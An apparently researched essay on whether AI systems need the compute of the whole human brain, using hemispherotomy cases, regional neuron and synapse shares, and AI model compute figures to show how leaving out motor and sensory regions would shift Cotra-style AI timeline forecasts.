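The figures for the first group come from *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis*, a review of treatments for a disease that inflames one side of the brain. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* describes the second group. Most of the six impaired patients in that group already had serious problems before surgery, and the doctors had no formal test scores to measure change.

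*Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) summarises the results for the six children, who were aged four to eight when surgeons in Paris operated on them. Their verbal comprehension took from three to more than eight years to recover. The review of treatments, apparently describing the same children, counts a verbal IQ above 70 as normal, although the average is 100, so "normal" in these reports can include people who find schoolwork very hard.

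The effects on the senses and muscles are more predictable. *Rasmussen Encephalitis* lists weakness on one side of the body, loss of half the visual field and problems with language as the most common side effects. People may still see quite well within the remaining field. *Large-scale resculpting of cortical circuits in children after surgical resection* reports largely normal visual perception in nine children who had lost anything from a small area to a whole hemisphere.

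Some people have only one hemisphere from birth. *Hemihydranencephaly*, a report on one such patient and earlier cases, concludes that a single hemisphere with an apparently intact brainstem is enough for higher cognitive abilities to develop. A mind therefore probably does not need both hemispheres even while it is learning, although doctors may be more likely to publish cases with surprisingly good outcomes.

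These cases suggest that much of human thought needs no more than about half the cortex. The remaining hemisphere has its own sensory, motor and association areas, so the cases don't show which half of an AI system's compute to remove. They also don't show that any part of the cortex can replace any other. Makin and Krakauer point out that the right hemisphere already contributes to language in most people, so language can shift to areas that were already partly responsible for it.

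### Movement signals across the brain

Leaving out a region's compute is simple only if the region has one job, and recordings from mice suggest that few regions do. In 2019, teams led by Simon Musall and Carsen Stringer reported that small, unprompted movements, such as whisker twitches, predicted a good deal of the activity across the mouse cortex.

The International Brain Laboratory, a group of research teams that share methods and data, has since looked for such signals in most of the brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. Each mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to move a pattern from the left or right of a screen to the centre, and earned a drop of water for a correct turn. Thin probes recorded electrical spikes in 279 brain areas during the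 task. The researchers could separate the spikes of about 75,700 neurons clearly enough to analyse each neuron individually.

Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. Fewer regions and fewer neurons responded to the pattern. But a mouse could express a decision only by turning the wheel, which makes it hard to separate deciding from preparing to move. A signal in a region also doesn't show that the animal needs that region. Meshulam and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which silencing regions that seemed to take part in a decision hardly changed the animals' behaviour.

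Neurons can carry a movement signal without mixing it with what the animal sees. Suppose a brighter pattern raises the firing rates of two neurons in a mouse equally, while running raises one rate and lowers the other by the same amount. The sum of the two rates then depends only on brightness, and the difference depends only on running. Treviño, Arias-Carrión and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroscience of Behavior*, report that large groups of neurons often keep the two signals separate in a similar way, though part of the activity reflects both.

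Removing either neuron would damage both signals, so a surgeon couldn't remove only the movement signal. A programmer might be able to leave it out by building a system that calculates only the sum. Mixed signals are therefore a good reason not to treat a brain region as a removable part, but a weaker reason to think that an AI system must reproduce everything in it.

They could even mean that a system without a body would save more than the share of motor cortex suggests, because some of the activity in other regions is also devoted to movement. It is unclear how much this applies to people, because movement and touch take up nearly half of a mouse's cortex but only about 14% of a human's.

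### Separate regions for language and reasoning

Thought doesn't seem to be spread evenly through the human cortex. *Language and Thought Are Not the Same Thing* (Fedorenko and Varley, 2016) reviews studies of people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all ability to understand or produce language. Some can still add, subtract and solve logic problems. In healthy people, the language regions respond strongly to sentences but not to arithmetic.

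Brain scans of mathematicians fit this pattern. In Amalric and colleagues' study, mathematical statements activated parts of the parietal, temporal and frontal lobes more than statements about subjects such as ancient Greece did. Sighted and blind mathematicians used largely the same regions, and the only clear difference was extra activity in the blind men's visual cortex. The regions for mathematics can therefore develop in people who learned advanced mathematics while blind.

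This makes it more plausible that a system could reason without copying the whole brain. But even if mathematics is separate from language, it may still depend on regions that control the body. The intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, is one of the main regions for mathematics and also helps guide the eyes and hands. Amalric and colleagues note that parietal regions and areas for eye movement are active together during mental arithmetic. Nobody knows whether arithmetic reuses the circuits that guide movement or uses separate ones nearby.

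The evidence for leaving out a region is therefore strongest for the areas of cortex that send commands to the muscles, because damage there can leave thought intact, and what these areas contribute to learning would affect training compute more than run-time compute. The evidence is weakest for parietal areas that serve both reasoning and guiding movement.

Early visual areas are an intermediate case. Blind people's achievements show that abstract thought doesn't need sight, but an AI system that reads charts and screenshots still has to process images.

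## How much compute AI systems use for perception, movement and reasoning

A large language model can generate text faster than people read using about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, far less than the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the whole brain. Models that control robots tend to be smaller, but no robot has human dexterity, so we can't tell from the models' size how much compute skilled movement needs.

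The functional method uses figures like these to estimate the whole brain's compute, by dividing an AI system's compute by the matching region's share of the brain. Both numbers are hard to estimate, and published results range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

### Moravec's retina

Moravec began estimating the brain's computing power in the early 1970s, when his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to judge depth from two camera images in real time. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

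Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, sets out the best-known version of the calculation. About a million nerve fibres carry signals out of the retina. Each reports on edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

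Moravec kept this figure for years but changed how he scaled it up. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he first scaled by neuron count and got 10^13 operations a second for the whole brain, then switched to volume in the 1990s and got 10^14. Scaling by his 1998 neuron counts, 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, would have given only 10^12. Scaling by synapses, using the ratios Carlsmith collected, gives 10^14 to 10^15.

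Moravec's figure for the retina is also uncertain, and it leaves out other things the retina does, such as anticipating motion, adapting to different light levels and suppressing vision during rapid eye movements. Carlsmith also looked at two neural networks that predict the signals of the retina's output cells. Extended to the whole retina, they would need about 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

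Carlsmith suspects that these networks use more compute than the retina's job requires, and a comparison with ordinary vision software supports him. One of the networks needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. An efficient image classifier needs half as much to identify objects in colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, at ten images a second. Predicting exactly when cells will fire seems to be harder than extracting the useful information from an image.

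### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

Carlsmith's own functional estimate starts from that classifier, EfficientNet-B2. On a standard test with 1,000 categories, its top five predictions include the right label for about 95% of images, which is roughly human accuracy. It uses 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

Recognising objects is only part of what the visual cortex does, and the classifier is not fully human-level even at that. The estimate therefore needs two more numbers:

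$$C \approx \frac{C_{AI} \times q}{s \times p}$$

Here $C_{AI}$ is the classifier's 10^10 FLOP/s, $q$ is the increase needed to make it as good as a person, $s$ is the region's share of the brain, and $p$ is the fraction of the region's work that the classifier does.

Carlsmith tries values of $q$ from 10 to 1,000. The eye sends the brain more detail than the classifier receives, and people recognise many more than 1,000 kinds of object. Classifiers also did 40% to 45% worse on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove clues such as familiar backgrounds.

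His values for $p$ are guesses between 1% and 10%. He isn't sure such a fraction exists, and compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

The table shows how much the choice of share matters if $q$ is 100 and $p$ is 1%. The shares come from the cell counts and cortical maps described earlier, and the synapse figure assumes that synapses are spread evenly over the cortex.

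| Region and measure | Share of the brain | Whole-brain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex, by synapses | 26% | 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Visual cortex, by neurons | 6% | 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Primary visual cortex only, by neurons | 1.2% | 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s |

The same classifier therefore leads to estimates that differ by a factor of 20. The guesses for $q$ and $p$ affect the estimates even more. When neuron counts are used throughout, Carlsmith's results range from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

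The choice of AI system can also change the result. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and labels several objects in one image, uses about 300 times as many operations per image as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith treats these comparisons as weak evidence that his main range, 10^13 to 10^17, is not far too low.

### Speech and translation

Chapter 40 of Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applies the same idea to several AI tasks. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 transcribed English and Mandarin about as accurately as people and needed 10^9 FLOP/s. Drexler assumed that the equivalent work takes at least 0.1% of the brain, which puts the whole brain at no more than 10^12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed 10^11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence a second. If translation takes 1% of the brain, the whole brain comes to 10^13 FLOP/s.

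AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes Drexler's conclusion that computers with 10^15 FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. The top of Carlsmith's range is 100 times that figure.

The 0.1% for speech looks low, since auditory cortex has roughly 1.4% of the brain's neurons and understanding speech also involves language regions. A larger share would make the estimate for the brain even lower. On the other hand, Deep Speech 2 only transcribed words, while a listener also understands them and notices who is talking and in what mood. The system may therefore have matched a smaller part of the brain than its accuracy suggests.

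The inventor Ray Kurzweil had made a similar estimate from software that locates sounds. He also used a share of 0.1%, but the software needed 10^11 calculations a second, so his figure for the brain was 100 times Drexler's figure from speech. Locating a sound is unlikely to be 100 times as hard as transcribing a sentence, so the gap is probably due more to differences between the two programs than to the brain.

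### Comparing parameters with synapses

We can also compare the number of parameters in a model with the number of synapses in a brain region, since parameters and synapses both store what a system has learned. A 2022 comparison covered language, vision and speech. It counted each synapse as one parameter and assumed that each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons has 1,000 synapses.

For language, it used Broca's and Wernicke's areas, two regions long associated with speaking and understanding. They take up three of about 50 Brodmann areas, which would be 6% of the cortex if the areas were all the same size, but their sizes differ. From this share, the comparison estimated 400 to 700 million neurons, and so 400 to 700 billion parameters. PaLM, a Google language model from that year, had 540 billion parameters, so language models seemed to have reached the brain's scale.

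That arithmetic is wrong, because 6% of 16 billion neurons is about 1 billion. The language regions would then have about 1 trillion synapses, nearly twice PaLM's parameter count. This doesn't overturn the conclusion, which was only meant to be right to within about a factor of ten. But with the 7,000 synapses per neuron used earlier for the cortex, the language regions would have about 12 times as many synapses as PaLM had parameters.

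Vision and speech models were far smaller than the brain's division of the cortex would imply. Vision takes up about 30% of the cortex, which would correspond to 3 to 5 trillion parameters, but leading image classifiers had around 100 million and the image generator Stable Diffusion had about 900 million. Hearing takes up 7%, which would correspond to about 1 trillion parameters, but OpenAI's Whisper transcribed speech with close to human accuracy using little more than 1 billion.

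One explanation is that the brain's vision and hearing do much more than these models. Besides labelling a scene, a person follows it as it changes, judges distances and predicts what will move. Another explanation is that the models are more efficient. Many vision models use the same few parameters to detect an edge in any part of an image, whereas the brain needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field.

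That second explanation also means that parameter counts are a poor guide to how much compute a vision model uses. EfficientDet-D7 has 52 million parameters but performs 3.25 × 10^11 operations on each image, or about 6,000 per parameter. A standard language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word).

### What current models use

That figure of two comes from one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. A language model with $P$ parameters that processes $t$ tokens a second therefore needs roughly

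$$C_{AI} \approx 2 \times P \times t$$

This applies to models that use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of them for each token, so they need correspondingly less compute.

Llama Nemotron Ultra, which NVIDIA released for download in 2025, has 253 billion parameters and needs 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s at ten tokens a second. EfficientDet-D7 needs 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s at ten images a second, although it has nearly 5,000 times fewer parameters. The gap between vision and language models is therefore much smaller when measured by operations than the 2022 comparison suggested. But the vision model still uses less compute than the language model, even though vision takes up more than four times as much of the cortex as language does.

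A robot model can use even more. The investment firm Activant Capital reports that Generalist AI, a robotics company, saw a sudden improvement once its models passed 7 billion parameters. Suppose that a model of that size takes in camera images and an instruction as 500 tokens, and does so afresh ten times a second. It would need

$$2 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 500 \times 10 = 7 \times 10^{13} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

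This is 14 times as much as the language model needs, even though the model doing it has one thirty-sixth as many parameters. The number of tokens and the rate are assumptions, and engineers can reduce the compute by processing images less often or reusing earlier results. But a system without a body might save a good deal of compute just by not having to watch and react continuously. An AI system that reads screenshots also processes images, but it can wait between them.

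The language model provides a more recent functional estimate of the brain's compute. If it does the work of the brain's language regions, which make up 6% of the cortex, scaling up by synapses gives about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and scaling up by neurons gives 4.5 × 10^14. But language models also write code and solve math problems, which the brain's language regions don't do. If the model did everything that association cortex does, the estimate by synapses would fall to 10^13 FLOP/s. No model from 2025 did all of that, and nobody knows which part of the brain a language model should be matched with.

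### Robots

Epoch AI found that the largest robot manipulation models, which control arms and hands, typically used about 1% as much training compute as the largest AI models of any kind. The comparison covers models up to August 2025.

| Model | Developer | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (robot control) | Physical Intelligence | 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Helix (robot control) | Figure AI | 8.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
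| GR00T-N1.5 (robot control) | NVIDIA | 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Llama Nemotron Ultra (language) | NVIDIA | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Grok 4 (language) | xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

The 1% figure comes from trend lines fitted to the largest models, and gaps between individual models can be much wider. Grok 4 took about 860 times as much compute to train as GR00T-N1.5 and about 8,000 times as much as π0.5. Epoch AI left out many robot models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their compute closely enough.

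Most of the compute used to train a robot model may have little to do with movement. Developers often start from a model already trained on text and images, and Epoch AI counts that earlier training too. Among the models Epoch AI checked, GR00T-N1.5 used the most compute for robot-specific training, about 10^23 FLOP, which was less than a fifth of its total.

The gap between models is also smaller in run-time compute than in training compute. A model's training compute is roughly proportional to its parameter count times the amount of training data. The Decoder's *Xiaomi Robotics 1 shows that more data beats bigger models* describes a long-standing rule that language models and their training data should grow at about the same rate. Under that rule, a model with a hundredth of the training compute would have about a tenth of the parameters and need about a tenth of the compute per token.

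Low compute would be good evidence that movement is cheap if robots moved as well as people do. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed what robots could do in February 2026 and found them typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Results varied widely between tasks:

- Warehouse robots picked up and moved varied objects with over 99% reliability, in places designed around them.
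- Physical Intelligence's robots folded T-shirts and shorts successfully 95% of the time, but harder items such as jeans only 75% of the time.
- The same company's robots averaged about 52% on a set of difficult household challenges that included unlocking a door with a key.
- A robot at Berkeley held and positioned planks for a simple IKEA shelf while a person did all the screwing.

Rivière and Denain consider the main obstacle to be handling objects or places a robot hasn't trained on, and few of the demonstrations showed a robot doing this. Navigation was much easier, partly because a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass. Robots already delivered food and inspected underwater pipes commercially. Because movement tasks differ so much in their demands, we can infer little from success at navigation about how much compute skilled manipulation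 needs.

Progress since then has been quick. Activant Capital reports that GEN-1, which Generalist AI presented in April 2026, averaged 99% success on several dexterous tasks, up from 64% for the company's previous model. It folded T-shirts 86 times in a row without help. Generalist AI chose these tasks, and high reliability on them doesn't show that the robot could assemble the shelf.

A lack of compute doesn't seem to be holding robots back. Epoch AI notes that many of the best robot models come from companies that train much larger models for other purposes, so these companies could have used more compute. It suspects that a shortage of robot data and hardware limits are holding robots back instead. Xiaomi's researchers found that a larger robot model performed better, but that adding data helped much more. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog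 Robotics Progress* adds that the vision and language models inside robots are usually good enough for their part of the job.

With enough data, robots might therefore match human dexterity using little more compute than they use now. They might also need far more, and developers may not have found this out because they still lack the data to train larger models. The current size of robot models fits both possibilities, so it can't confirm or refute Erdil's argument that evolution has made the brain especially efficient at movement.

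### Reasoning without a body

In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. This shows that a machine can do mathematics at the highest level without controlling a body, but not how much compute such work takes relative to a brain's.

Systems that can do this still make mistakes about what they see. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when a question counted only if they got it right on every attempt, including slightly different versions of it. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the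 73% partly reflects how they chose the questions.

Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. If a model misreads an image at the start, reasoning for longer may not correct the error. A system for cognitive work may therefore need more or better visual processing.

Reasoning ability doesn't transfer easily to movement either. When Anthropic had its Claude models control a robot arm directly, newer models were better at reaching and grasping but completed the full task at most 5.5% of the time. They did far better when they used a separate model trained to turn camera images and instructions into arm movements. Skilled movement seems to need its own training, so leaving that training out probably does little harm to a model's reasoning.

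The run-time compute for reasoning depends on how many tokens a model generates as well as on its size. At 5 × 10^11 operations per token, Llama Nemotron Ultra would need 5 × 10^13 operations to generate a 100-token answer. If it first generated 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it would need about 5 × 10^16, a thousand times as many.

Whether that is a lot depends on how long a person would take. If a person would take an hour, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do 3.6 × 10^18 operations, about 70 times as many as the model uses for its 100,000 tokens. But a developer can run many attempts at once and keep the best. A thousand attempts of that length would use about 14 times as much compute as the brain does in that hour.

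## How much the estimate falls when parts are left out

Leaving out the parts of the brain that control movement lowers a compute estimate by 6% to 28%. Leaving out the whole cerebellum lowers it by 2% to 86%, depending mainly on whether compute scales with the number of synapses or neurons. These reductions start from Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. His mechanistic method gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

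### What each cut removes

The table combines the shares from earlier sections and counts a fifth to a third of the cerebellum as motor.

| Parts removed | Share of neurons | Share of synapses | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cerebellum | 80% (74% to 86%) | 5% (2% to 26%) | 10% (6% to 18%) |
| Motor cortex and the motor part of the cerebellum | 17% to 28% | No sound figure (about 8%) | 6% to 11% |
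| The same, plus the cortex for hearing and touch | 19% to 31% | No sound figure (about 22%) | 16% to 23% |
| All sensory and motor cortex, plus the motor part of the cerebellum | 24% to 38% | No sound figure (about 48%) | 28% to 47% |

Three table cells have no reliable figure because nobody has counted the synapses in each of these human regions. The numbers in brackets assume that synapses are spread evenly within the cortex and within the cerebellum. The energy figures in the same rows rest on a similar assumption about energy use, but scans of living people show that this assumption is roughly right for the cortex.

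Some of the ranges are too narrow because the areas for hearing, touch and movement each come from a single estimate. If all three were 50% larger, the 22% in the third row would rise to about 33%. The table also leaves out the parts of the brainstem, thalamus and basal ganglia that serve the senses and muscles. Including them could not change the energy column much, because everything outside the cortex and cerebellum uses about 7% of the brain's energy.

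Removing the whole cerebellum is the largest cut in the table by neurons, but probably the smallest by synapses. Removing the sensory and motor regions eliminates about ten times as many synapses.

The last two rows don't suit a system that does cognitive work, because it would still need hearing and vision. A better match is to leave out the parts in the second row and the cortex for touch. That removes 18% to 29% of the neurons and, if synapses are evenly spread, about 15% of the synapses.

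### Which measure fits which cost

In Carlsmith's budget, the compute for both passing signals and learning depends on how many spikes reach synapses. Leaving out a region therefore removes its share of those spikes. The synapse column gives that share if synapses in every region receive spikes at the same average rate.

The energy column helps to check that assumption. If spikes reached the average synapse in the cerebellum ten times as often as in the cortex, the cerebellum's 5% of the synapses would handle about 34% of the signals. But that much signalling should use a lot of energy, and the cerebellum uses only about a tenth of the brain's total. Its share of the signals is therefore probably much closer to 5% than to 34%.

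Working out when each neuron fires is a separate cost, and the neuron column fits it only if every neuron costs the same. Carlsmith considers three models of a neuron:

- A simple threshold, checked every 10 milliseconds, costs about 100 FLOP/s.
- A model by Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many firing patterns seen in real neurons, takes 13 operations per millisecond, or 13,000 FLOP/s.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the channels in the cell's membrane, takes 120 operations per tenth of a millisecond, or about a million FLOP/s.

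Leaving out the cerebellum reduces the compute estimate by 80% only if the simulation uses the same model for every neuron, so that a granule cell with four inputs takes as much compute as a cortical neuron with thousands.

One good reason to doubt that the compute requirements are equal is that a program may not need to update every neuron at every step. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that it could collect a neuron's inputs over a period and then calculate all of its spikes together. Rahul Sarpeshkar seems to count the compute for a firing decision only when a neuron fires. On that approach, a granule cell that is silent most of the time needs very little compute.

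The other reason is that a neuron with more inputs can do more complicated things with them. Its dendrites may combine nearby inputs before the signals reach the cell body. Dario Amodei argued that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much this can add, because a tree can't have more of these combining steps than it has inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 operations without such steps and 1,120 with ten of them. A granule cell could have at most four such steps. Amodei also suggested leaving out the cerebellum for some tasks, but his argument about dendrites implies that this would reduce the estimate by much less than 80%.

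This matters most for the highest estimates. David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial neural network that uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. Carlsmith multiplies this by 10^11 neurons to get 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, though he doubts that so much is necessary. If only the 16 billion cortical neurons are that complicated, and Izhikevich's model is enough for granule cells, the cortex would need about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. All 69 billion granule cells together would need only about 10^15 FLOP/s, so leaving them out would barely lower the estimate.

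So justifying the 80% cut requires believing both that neurons are complicated and that the simplest neurons in the brain are about as complicated as the rest.

If both kinds of cost matter, the share of compute removed is

$$x = w \, x_s + (1 - w) \, x_n$$

Here $x_s$ and $x_n$ are the shares of synapses and neurons removed, and $w$ is the fraction of the total compute that comes from spikes at synapses. Without the cerebellum, the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s falls to 9.5 × 10^14 if synapses account for all of the compute, to about 6 × 10^14 if synapses and neurons account for half each, and to 2 × 10^14 if neurons account for all of it.

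### Small next to the uncertainty

An 80% cut would divide the estimate by five, which is about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Carlsmith's range of 10^13–10^17 FLOP/s spans four orders of magnitude. The cut would lower it to 2 × 10^12–2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which mostly overlaps with the original range.

In the synapse estimate, the number of synapses and the average firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of ten, and the number of operations per spike by a factor of 100. A better measurement of any of these would improve the estimate more than settling what the cerebellum does.

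Removing the whole cerebellum and all sensory and motor cortex would leave 8% to 11% of the brain's neurons, so an estimate based on neuron count would fall roughly tenfold. Carlsmith doubts that leaving out parts of the brain could lower the estimate this much, and doing so does require an extreme removal, one that would also take away vision. The same removal would only halve an estimate based on synapse count.

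If a system is known not to need motor cortex, that region's share should come off the central estimate, despite the estimate's wide range. But the corrected figure will not be much more reliable than the original.

### From a smaller model to an earlier date

Forecasters care about the brain's compute mainly because it affects how much compute they expect training to take. They often measure progress in "effective compute", which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, dividing the requirement by $k$ brings the date forward by

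$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander compares the 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute projected in brain-based forecasts with the 10.7-fold growth estimated from later Epoch AI data. A fivefold cut in training compute equals about 15 months of growth at the slower rate and about 8 months at the faster one.

A model that is five times smaller should save more than that, because it also needs less training data. In Cotra's forecast, the number of training examples grows as the model's size to the power 0.8. Each example also takes compute in proportion to the model's size, so the total grows as

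$$P \times P^{0.8} = P^{1.8}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. A fivefold smaller model would therefore need about 18 times less compute to train.

Newer evidence makes the saving slightly larger. The blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* discussed a study in which DeepMind trained over 400 language models and found that developers should double the training data whenever they double a model's size. Jacob Hilton pointed out in the comments that this changes Cotra's exponent from 0.8 to 1. Training compute then grows as the square of the model's size, so a model one-fifth the size needs 1/25 of the compute. nostalgebraist added that Cotra had allowed for a broad range of exponents, including 1 and above, so the finding mattered less to the forecast than it first seemed.

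Cutting the estimate 18- to 25-fold brings the date forward by 15 to 16 months if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and by 27 to 30 months if it grows 3.6-fold. These figures assume that leaving out the cerebellum saves 80% of the model. If it saves only 5%, the cerebellum's share of the synapses, the date comes forward by about two weeks at the faster rate and a month at the slower one. Removing all sensory and motor cortex and the motor part of the cerebellum, which together hold about 48% of the synapses, brings the date forward by six or seven months at the faster rate.

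Not all of Cotra's forecast depends on the human brain's size in this way. It is a weighted average of several guesses about how much training is necessary, which Cotra calls anchors. According to Epoch AI's summary, the weights are as follows:

- Three anchors based on neural networks have 65% of the weight. They tie both the model's size and its training data to the brain's compute, so a fivefold cut saves 18- to 25-fold.
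- One based on the genome has 10%. It sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, which fixes the amount of data, so a fivefold cut saves only fivefold.
- One based on a human lifetime has 5%. It counts the brain's computation from birth to age 32, and a fivefold cut again saves fivefold.
- One based on evolution has 10%. It assumes that the average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode worm, so the size of the human cerebellum makes no difference.

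The last 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low, and leaving out brain regions doesn't affect that either. Averaged over all these weights, a fivefold cut in the brain's compute reduces training compute about 10-fold. That brings the date forward by about a year at the faster rate and somewhat less than two years at the slower one. This is only a rough guide, because the median date of a forecast doesn't necessarily move by the average of the changes to its parts.

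Other choices in the forecast change the estimate much more. The three neural network anchors differ in how much experience is needed to determine whether a change to a model's behaviour was an improvement. The central estimate for training is 10^32 FLOP if seconds or minutes are enough, and 10^37 if it takes weeks or years. This difference is five orders of magnitude, compared with at most 1.4 for leaving out the cerebellum. Cotra considered the amount of experience needed to be the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast.

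Regional shares would matter more if progress in AI slowed sharply, because a given cut in the compute estimate would then bring the date forward by more. Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending would double every two years and the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. If algorithms also become twice as efficient every two and a half years, the middle of Cotra's range, effective compute grows only about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, an 18- to 25-fold cut would bring the date forward by more than three years.

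Converting brain shares into dates this way is also somewhat artificial. As nostalgebraist notes, Cotra's forecast is based on when a model will use a certain amount of compute to run, and it does not account for how much models that use less compute improve in the meantime. Leaving out a brain region lowers that threshold without making any actual model more capable.

### What went wrong in Cotra's forecast

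Cotra released the report in 2020 in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, and described its numerical estimates there as "very much in flux". The report's middle estimate for transformative AI was around 2050. Alexander now thinks that is about twenty years too late, but that most of Cotra's reasoning has held up well.

He relies on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's data with Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the forecast, which added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Crox found that both the original and the update were close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computing would become cheaper. Both left out the trend towards longer training runs, but their largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve, at about 30% a year instead of 200%.

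Cotra's estimate came mainly from one study of image classifiers. By 2019, the best of them needed 44 times less compute than a 2012 model to reach the same accuracy. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of only about 70% a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers couldn't test their improvements on it directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task.

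An error in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress soon becomes larger than any correction for brain regions. If algorithms improve threefold each year instead of 1.3-fold, the forecast is wrong by a factor of 2.3 after one year, 5.3 after two, and about 150 after six. The error is therefore slightly larger than a fivefold cut in training compute after two years, and larger than even the 25-fold cut after six.

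By contrast, the choice of anchors mattered little. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the result. Growth rates mattered more. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's version, the forecast date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. A second change, based on how much AI research existing systems could already automate, moved it to about 2030.

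Alexander also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who thought the forecast was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander suggests that a range for each input might have shown which ones mattered most. The same test can be applied to brain shares. Varying the saving from leaving out the cerebellum between 5% and 80% moves the date by little more than a year at recent growth rates, whereas replacing the assumed growth rates with measured ones moved Davidson's date by more than five years.
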